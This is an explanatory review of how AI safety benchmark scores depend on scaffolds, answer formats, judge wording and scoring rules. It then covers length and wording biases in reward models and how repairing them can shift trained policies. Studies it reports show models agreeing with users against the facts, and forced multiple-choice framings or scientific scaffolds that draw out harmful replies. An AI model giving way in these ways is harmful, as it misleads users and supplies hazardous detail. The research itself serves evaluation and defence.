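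Before collecting any data, Gringras published the study's hypotheses, its scoring rules and a 2-point margin for calling two conditions equivalent. Gringras departed from this preregistered plan in several places. For example, the original "sycophancy" items turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras kept them as a control and registered proper sycophancy items in an addendum. After exclusions, most of which were 2,000 replies from the wrong Gemini model, 60,112 scored replies remained.

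The models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra failure for every 14 items. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without that model, the drop is 5.6 points.

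These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. With the critic, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.6% on TruthfulQA, but it fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ passages that contain the answer. The critic's instructions may explain the fall. In a follow-up that kept the number of calls constant, stern instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and the models more often replied that the passage didn't contain the answer when it did.

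The sharpest contrast is on sycophancy. Map-reduce raised the average by only 0.4 points, but the share of items on which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% when asked directly to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same items. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 points to 2.4 and moved Opus from first place to third among the five models with valid data. The sub-questions the models wrote may partly explain the change. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Both models gave in to the user more often on those items, though this does not prove the mentions were the cause.

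### How map-reduce drops the options

Suppose a TruthfulQA item asks what happens to chewing gum after someone swallows it, and lists several options. The scaffold first sends the whole item to the model and asks it to split the task. The model might write two sub-questions, one about how the body digests gum and one about what doctors advise. The scaffold then sends each sub-question to a fresh copy of the model, called a worker, which answers in free text without seeing the original item or its options. In a last call, the model receives the original item, the options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

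Gringras logged 150 such runs. Option labels appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step (the rest include items that never had options), 75 of the 150 inputs to the last step, and only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The run still ends with a letter, which a program compares with the answer key, and the result looks like any other TruthfulQA score. But most of the work went into answering an open-ended question that the benchmark doesn't contain.

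To see how much this matters, Gringras appended the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items on five models. The table shows the number of safe or correct answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
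| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options therefore seem to be the main cause of the loss for Opus and not a cause for Llama 4. The percentages are rough, because the note also changed the workers' instructions and the intervals are wide (4% to 67% for GPT-5.2). A smaller test is consistent with them. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, a map-reduce chain built in the LangChain framework, whose workers do see the original question, lost 4 points, while Gringras's own version lost 28. Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When models reasoned at length without splitting the task, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same items.

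A company that deploys this exact pipeline should expect the lower scores. But the scores are weak evidence that models become less truthful or more biased when they work as agents, because for most models much of the loss disappears once the workers are given the answer options.

### With options and without

A second experiment compared the formats directly. Gringras wrote an open-ended version of each of 220 items and gave both versions to five of the models, collecting 4,400 replies. This experiment was not part of the preregistration, but Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data.

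| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised all three safety scores and lowered the score for general knowledge, so no single correction converts scores from one format to the other. (The control on facts about AI had only ten items, and its interval runs from −16 to +15.) The size of the change also depended on the model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 rose 2.9 points, from 57.1% to 60.0%, while Opus 4.6 rose 32.9 points, from 42.1% to 75.0%, which reversed their order.

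Half of these replies went through a scaffold in which three calls each received the full question and a fourth combined their answers. On multiple-choice items, the scaffold and direct prompts each produced 772 correct answers out of 1,100. On open-ended items, the scaffold produced 837 correct answers and direct prompts produced 843. A scaffold that passes the question on intact therefore made almost no difference overall.

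The comparison of formats has a serious confound. A program marked the multiple-choice replies against an answer key, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open-ended ones with separate instructions for each benchmark. If the judge was lenient about sycophancy, the open-ended score would rise even if the models behaved identically. The fall on MMLU is evidence against leniency on every benchmark, but not against leniency on one. A model-run audit of 30 open-ended BBQ replies found no lenient verdicts, but it did not cover the other benchmarks. Some of the MMLU difference comes from questions that make little sense without their options. Dropping three of these questions reduced the difference from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the direct condition. The differences of 5 to 20 points therefore combine the effects of the format and the scoring method.

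### Changing the scoring rule

Changing the scoring rule alone can change a finding. For the benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless requests, an earlier version of Gringras's study detected refusals by searching for set phrases, although the registered plan called for a judge model. The two methods agreed poorly (kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Only one of five exploratory findings stayed essentially the same after the switch to the judge. An apparent 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6-point rise, and the share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak harmful information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

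In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring program accepted any standalone capital letter when it found no clearly marked answer, so it counted a reply beginning with the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. With this error, two frameworks scored 48 points apart on the factual control. The gap fell to 15 points when the program accepted only valid letters.

The wording of a judge model's instructions can also change a benchmark's results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had the same judge model classify the same replies to 400 harmful requests with each version. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only about 2 percentage points. The models at the top and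 bottom of the safety ranking kept their places, but several in the middle changed theirs. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording is most accurate.

### What a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 means

Many readers want one number for how safe a model is. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how far such a number reflects stable differences between models. Suppose each model had a true average over all the scaffolds and benchmarks an evaluator might reasonably have used. Let σ²(model) be the variance of these true averages, and σ²(error) the variance that comes from having used only a few particular scaffolds and benchmarks. Then

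G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(error)).

A value of 1 means that the observed averages put the models in exactly the same order as their true averages would, and 0 means that the observed differences are all error. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual thresholds as 0.70 for decisions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individuals.

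Gringras obtained G = 0.251 from five models, four conditions and four benchmarks. The estimated σ²(model) is about 0.00069, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 points. G then implies an error of about 4.5 points, so models typically differ by less than the error in measuring that difference. The largest source of error is that models rank differently on different benchmarks.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, because five models are too few to estimate a variance well. So the composite score could be worthless or good enough for decisions about individual models. The estimate also rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes only that nobody should base a decision to release a model on this composite. G also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally safe, G will be low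 no matter how precise the test is.

The study's variance figures can make scaffolds seem less important than they are. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in individual results, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The choice of scaffold explains only 0.5%, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as with Opus and Llama 4. Even so, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four conditions.

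A larger dataset gives firmer estimates, though for ability at agent tasks and not for safety. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. For rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the models themselves it was between 0.15 and 0.84. With unlimited tasks but only n scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed

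σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/n),

where σ²(model × scaffold) is the variance that arises because different scaffolds suit different models. If the two variances are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, the ceiling is 0.67. In practice, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of model rankings, so money spent on more questions would often do more good if spent on more scaffolds.

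### Eighteen ways to analyse the same data

A result may also depend on the analyst's choices. To make a specification curve, an analyst runs every combination of a set of defensible choices and plots the results in order of size. Gringras's main curve has 18 combinations: three sets of benchmarks (all four, without sycophancy, without XSTest/OR-Bench), three sets of models (all six, without Opus, without DeepSeek), and two treatments of replies from which the program could not extract an answer (count them as unsafe or drop them).

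Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 analyses, to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds with direct prompts, and every drop was statistically significant. ReAct had a small effect that was significant in only 12 of them. In a broader set of analyses that varied nine choices, the odds fell in 249 of the 256 that included map-reduce.

So the fall does not depend on one analyst's choices. But the 18 analyses reuse the same replies, and in all of them the workers lacked the options, so their agreement does not show why the scores fell. A specification curve cannot detect a fault that every specification shares. This study's curve did not reveal the misread "I", which Gringras found by reading replies next to their scores.

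### Leaderboard questions that depend on the configuration

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, varied how a test was run and recorded the effect on each question. Twelve open models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. In 24 of them, which combined four prompt formats with six option orders, the model wrote an answer. In the other two, a program computed the probability the model assigned to each option's text as a continuation of the question and took the most probable option as the model's answer. The score of gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration.

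Four of the models came first in at least one configuration. Two of these wins were by one and three questions and mean little. The other two models won clearly, gemma4-31b in 16 configurations by a median of about 180 questions and qwen3-14b in 8 by about 100. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b in all six option orders.

The low end of gemma4-31b's range, 31%, comes from the probability method, which suits some tasks far better than others. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 22 models, asking for a letter gave 77.8% on ARC-Challenge and the probability method gave 41.5%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a story, the probability method did better, with 70.8% against 34.4%. The 31% is therefore a poor estimate of what gemma4-31b knows, even though widely used evaluation software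 applies the probability method by default.

Parupudi also calls a question fragile for a model if its result differs in even one of the 26 configurations. Neighbouring models on the leaderboard were tied on the questions that were stable for both, and fragile questions accounted for about 96% of the gaps between them. Parupudi correctly infers that the stable questions do not support the order of neighbouring models, but the test is very strict. A model gets no credit for a question it answers correctly in 25 of the 26 configurations, and only 72 to 336 questions per pair were stable for both models. A better model could be right more often on thousands of fragile questions and still tie on the stable ones. The change of winner between letters and digits is stronger evidence that the leaderboard depends on its configuration.

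### When a format effect is an error

Whether such an effect is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. The test isn't meant to measure how a model handles letters as opposed to digits, so if relabelling the options changes the ranking, the test is flawed. Removing the options can change what the test measures, in which case the scores with and without them can differ and both be correct.

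WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave its questions to two small open models, with and without the answer options. With options, the models almost never refused, even on questions they refused in most open-ended attempts, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the others. It is an error to treat the multiple-choice score, which measures what a model knows, as evidence of how often it refuses open-ended questions.

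The instruction to answer with a letter seems to suppress refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten of the components that contribute most to the choice of letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random components in the same layers had little effect. Because the rise is small, competition between choosing a letter and refusing may be only part of the explanation.

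In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further, writing 300 questions that asked how to do something harmful and offered four answers, all harmful. A model could decline only by ignoring the format. Across 14 models, the average share of English replies with concrete harmful detail rose from 5.0% for the open question to 51.7% when models were told to choose an option and explain why. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than most, giving harmful replies to fewer than 6% of these questions in any format. But on questions written by language models, their highest rates ranged from 12% to 83% for GPT-5 and from 57% to nearly 100% for Claude Sonnet 4, depending on which model wrote the questions.

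Adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", cut the share of harmful replies from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek V3.2, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The forced-choice figures are relevant to software that makes a model fill in a form with fixed choices. They would overstate the risk in an ordinary chat, while the open-ended figures would understate the risk in the form.

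Likewise, a scaffold's influence is error when ranking models, but part of what the test should measure when approving a product. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five scientific scaffolds. They used the same requests and judges in both conditions, which avoids the confound in Gringras's comparison of formats. GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful reply to 2% of the requests in at least one of three attempts. The figure was also 2% inside the scaffold STELLA, but 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna showed no increase in any of the five scaffolds when asked directly, but an attack that rewrote each request in light of earlier refusals succeeded on 2% of requests to the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the scaffolds. A laboratory that approved DrugAgent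 because of GPT-5.2's 2% result would have relied on a figure that was correct for the model alone but not for the model inside DrugAgent.

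## Answer length and wording in reward models

An evaluator writes the scoring rule for a benchmark or judge model, but a reward model learns its rule from people's choices between replies. As a result, it can learn to give higher scores to long answers or certain phrasings, even though nobody intended it to.

### Training on pairs of replies

Write R(x, y) for the score a reward model gives to reply y for prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison, turns the scores of two replies into a predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂:

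P = exp(R(x, y₁)) / (exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the gap R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂). If y₁ scores 2 and y₂ scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Training minimises the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice people actually made. If they chose y₁, the loss on this pair is 0.31. Widening the gap to 2 raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13.

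Length doesn't appear in the formula, but a reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the choices. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred reply was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three datasets. On the last dataset, a reward model whose only input is which reply is longer would have an average loss of 0.693 if it scored both replies equally. If it gave the longer reply 0.54 points more, its predictions would match the 63.1% and the loss would fall to 0.658, so training pushes it towards a bonus for length.

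A real reward model also sees the content, and it would need no such bonus if content explained every choice. But nothing in the training objective forces the model to rely on content, as Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*.

### Three meanings of length neutrality

Calling a reward model "neutral about length" can mean that length and reward are uncorrelated across some set of replies. It can also mean that changing a reply's length without changing its quality leaves its score unchanged. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this second kind for models that score single steps of a mathematical solution, and finds that padding a step tends to raise its score. A third meaning is that length alone never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

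Zero correlation between length and score is a poor target because useful detail makes replies longer. If a patient asks about the side effects of a drug, a reply that lists all four common ones is longer and better than a reply that lists one. In a collection with many such pairs, a perfect reward model would give longer replies higher scores, and a model with zero correlation would have to score the complete ones too low. The correlation also depends on the collection, so the same reward model can have zero correlation on one set of prompts but not on another.

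The other two meanings are invariances to lengthening a reply. The stricter one requires replies of equal quality to get equal scores. This is hard to test because padding can itself make a reply worse, and a reader may reasonably prefer the short version of a correct solution. The other requires only that a wrong answer never score higher than a right one because of length. It allows for that preference by permitting a small bonus or penalty for length, provided that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger.

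### How the preference for long answers came to light

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that models wrote longer replies after training with a reward model, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues traced much of the increase to the reward models. They trained Llama-7B on human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

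They then sorted the replies into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. On WebGPT, gains within bands made up only 2% of the total gain, so almost all of it came from a shift to longer replies. Gains within bands made up 27% of the total on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

A further experiment replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured only how close a reply came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The automated judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave longer text than the model trained on the length formula produced, yet won only 48% of comparisons.

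Balancing the training data so that longer and shorter replies were preferred equally often gave mixed results. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Judge models also preferred longer answers. On AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, a judge compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) gave the baseline, a version of GPT-4, extra instructions about length and compared the resulting replies with its usual ones. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

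Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(standardised length difference) + instruction term.

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on a given model, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if both replies had been equally long. With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, if a model's longer replies win because they contain more useful detail, the regression can attribute the advantage to length and remove it.

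### Newer reward models that penalise verbosity

Developers of later reward models curated their training data to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa and four recent ones from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem they prepared a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a verbose correct one (477). A language model produced the verbose solution by expanding the concise one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after a repair.

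| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. It scored 83.7% on verbose solutions only because the longer solution in that test is always correct. The four newer models do worse when the correct solution is verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution on 19% of problems when the correct one was concise and on 44% when it was verbose. If expanding the correct solutions introduced mistakes, part of this drop in accuracy would be justified.

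Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated training data, though they did not retrain the models without it. On RewardBench2, a broader collection of replies, the same four models still tended to give longer replies higher rewards, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A developer who looked only at these correlations would conclude that the models still favoured length and might penalise it further. That would worsen the errors on the maths problems.

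### Removing a direction from the activations

The repair works on the reward model's activations just before it computes the score. Let h be the list of activations for one reply. Fein and colleagues average h over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a difference-of-means direction p. They then remove the part of each h that lies along p:

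h′ = h − (p·h)p.

Suppose there are only two activations, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then p·h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. If the model computes its score as w·h with w = (1, 0.5), the score falls from 2.5 to 0.5. With w = (1, −2), it rises from 0 to 2. The same operation can therefore correct a model that rewards verbosity and one that penalises it, without anyone specifying which error the model makes.

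The gap between concise and verbose accuracy shrinks for all five models in the table. It drops from 25 points to about 6 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa loses its bias but ends up with about chance accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 falls from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems. The repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

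The method reads activations only at the final layer and the last token of the reply. It assumes that length is encoded there, along one direction. To test whether one direction is enough, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate verbose from concise solutions by their activations. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random verbose solution above a random concise one, was between 0.84 and 1.00. They then removed the direction the classifier had used and trained a new one, which reached 0.51 to 0.66 on four models but 0.77 on Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. That model therefore encodes length along more than one direction.

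The choice of the last layer is less well supported. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, searched two other reward models for neurons whose activity followed length or formatting, and found most of them in the early layers. Information from early layers can still reach the last one, so this doesn't rule out a repair there. But if length has already influenced how later layers represent correctness, removing one direction from the last layer may not undo that influence. Probe results for other properties also depend on the layer.

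### Corrections that target the correlation

Other corrections change the score directly. Huang and colleagues estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it from the score. Shinoda and colleagues applied this correction to the reward model FsfairX on a benchmark with an easy part, where the better reply is longer and more heavily formatted, and a hard part, where the worse reply is. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy part and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard part. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction replaced a bias toward longer, more formatted replies with a bias toward shorter, plainer ones.

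Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler method, which sets the neurons they identified to their typical values. On FsfairX, it avoided this trade-off but barely changed the bias. The model scored 89.0% on the easy part and 49.0% on the hard part.

The correlation also depends on how one pools the data. When Fein and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' correction to AlpacaEval replies, the average size of the correlation over all prompts together fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among the 64 replies to a single prompt it rose slightly from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing a direction reduced the correlation within a prompt to 0.04. The correlation within a prompt matters more in practice because a reward model selects among replies to the same prompt.

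This test used a new direction computed from the longest and shortest replies to each prompt. Those replies may differ in useful content as well as length, so a repair based on this direction may also remove some credit for detail. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the repaired model's selections won 46% of length-controlled comparisons with the original model's selections, while the other four repaired models won 51% to 54%.

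### Option position and hedging

A reward model that scores each reply separately can still depend on the order of options in the prompt. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and scored replies of the form "The answer is B". On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions (RStd) ranged from 7.6 points for Skywork-Llama-8B to 27.7 for DeBERTa. On MMLU, the figures for these two models were 0.8 and 15.0. Removing directions associated with position reduced DeBERTa's GSM8K figure to 4.3 but left Skywork-Llama-8B's almost unchanged at 7.7. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, DeBERTa favoured the last option and the other four models favoured the first.

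A reward model should not be invariant to hedging, because it should score a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. On the GSM8K questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in fewer than 6% of cases. Across all datasets and models, hedging the correct answer increased how often it lost to a plain wrong one by an average of 23 percentage points.

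Removing a hedging direction nearly eliminated this penalty, but it also weakened a useful preference for plain correct answers. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it originally scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time, and this fell to 65.4% after the removal. On questions it ranked wrongly, the figure fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. The modified model therefore tended to score hedged answers higher where its ranking was unreliable, which the original did not.

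The method failed on agreement with the user. On 24% to 63% of the questions that the five models otherwise ranked correctly, they preferred a wrong answer when the user had suggested it. Removing an agreement direction also removed agreement with correct suggestions. On the GSM8K questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had ranked wrongly, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96% of the time before the removal and 28% afterward.

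### Rewording both replies

A reward model can pick up many features besides length from its training data. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each have one better and one worse reply. Some transformations add material from a fixed template, others imitate typos or paraphrase the text, and others target code, maths or safety prompts.

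Few of these changes preserve quality exactly. For example, stray quotation marks around a reply may justify a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly test whether the ranking stays the same when both replies are changed in comparable ways. The table shows results for one of the ten models they tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
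|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91% | 92% |
| A character missing from 30% of words | 91% | 88% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Answer formats of the two maths solutions swapped | 95% | 73% |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Comment "bad" on the better program, "good" on the worse | 93% | 22% |

Swapping the formats also exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In its maths pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can choose correctly without checking the maths. The misleading code comments are a harsher test, because people only write such comments on purpose. The paraphrase test is closer to ordinary use, but the paraphrasing model may have changed the meaning of some replies.

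The changes sometimes raised accuracy. QRM-Llama3.1-8B went from 71% to 83% when Wu and colleagues appended empty phrases such as "and true is true". Among the seven reward models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained one on replies with human ratings s and added a penalty for scoring a reply y differently from its paraphrase ỹ. The training loss is the average of

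(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

with α set to 10. The table gives accuracy on the original and transformed pairs.

| Part of the benchmark | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | With penalty: original | With penalty: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
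| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On hard chat, the penalty cut the accuracy lost to transformation by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. The benefit extended beyond paraphrase. The average loss under the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss under paraphrase hardly changed. On safety, the penalty lowered accuracy on both the original and the transformed pairs.

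Each reward model selected the best of 64 replies, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the selections. It preferred the selection from the model with the penalty to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have shared some preferences with the model with the penalty.

Srivastava and colleagues avoid paraphrases because rewording can change the content. Instead, they take two replies to one question, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the pair a tie, since neither reply answers it. The training loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so the reward model should learn not to reward differences in length or style between two irrelevant replies. They combine these ties with pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one aspect of a reply, such as its accuracy.

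In one comparison, accuracy on a reconstruction of reWordBench rose from 60.0% with standard training to 67.9% with the added pairs, and accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 85.2%. A reward model can therefore become more stable without losing accuracy, although the added pairs also taught the model more about quality, which probably explains part of the gain.

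## What happens after a length preference is removed

Developers often check a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of replies and then use its scores for training. This practice assumes that removing one unwanted preference leaves everything else unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can hold on the fixed collection but fail in the trained model. In this failure, which the paper calls reward bias substitution, the repair weakens one unwanted preference and the trained model shifts along another.

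### How training uses a reward

A policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that already follows instructions, and looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own replies. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so β sets the price of moving away from the starting point. The best policy is

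π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for R and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*) for each prompt. Only the KL term depends on π, and the objective is highest when that term is zero, at π = π*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies with rewards 2 and 1, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 1. After training, the odds in favour of the better reply are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the odds unchanged, because Z(x) cancels the factor this adds to both probabilities. Doubling both rewards raises the odds to 7.4 to 1, as halving β would. The ranking of the replies is the same in all three cases.

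Adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt is harmless. Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, so preference data cannot determine the constant, and it does not affect the trained policy. The scale of the rewards does affect the policy, but rescaling them does not change the score on a benchmark that counts correct rankings.

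A length correction is meant to change the policy, and it does so by subtracting different amounts from different replies to the same prompt. It usually also changes the scale of the reward. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, subtracting the length term raises the reward's standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had been offsetting the other terms. If β stays the same, the larger scale has the unintended effect of moving the policy further from its starting point during training.

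### How one bias replaces another

The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and replies on which developers check a reward model. To correct for length, a developer can fit the rewards on this set as a weighted sum of measurable features:

R = g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + … + remainder.

The developer then subtracts g₁ · length from the reward. A second fit on the same set gives a length weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so on the audit distribution the correction removes only the dependence on length. But training depends on the total reward of the replies the policy can produce, and in those replies length may be correlated with other features.

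Suppose the policy has two candidate replies to a trivia question. The table shows what each feature contributes to the reward.

| Reply | Length | Confidence | Correctness | Total | Total without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged, correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With β at 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the correct reply 62% of the time under the original reward and 38% under the corrected one. The confidence bonus is 1.5 in both cases, but the correction removed the length bonus that had been offsetting it.

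In the simplest model that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, removing a length weight a changes the policy's average confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference policy's replies and both features have a standard deviation of 1. If a and β are 1 and ρ is −0.5, average confidence rises by half a standard deviation. If ρ is zero, average confidence does not change, so substitution requires length to be correlated with some other unwanted feature.

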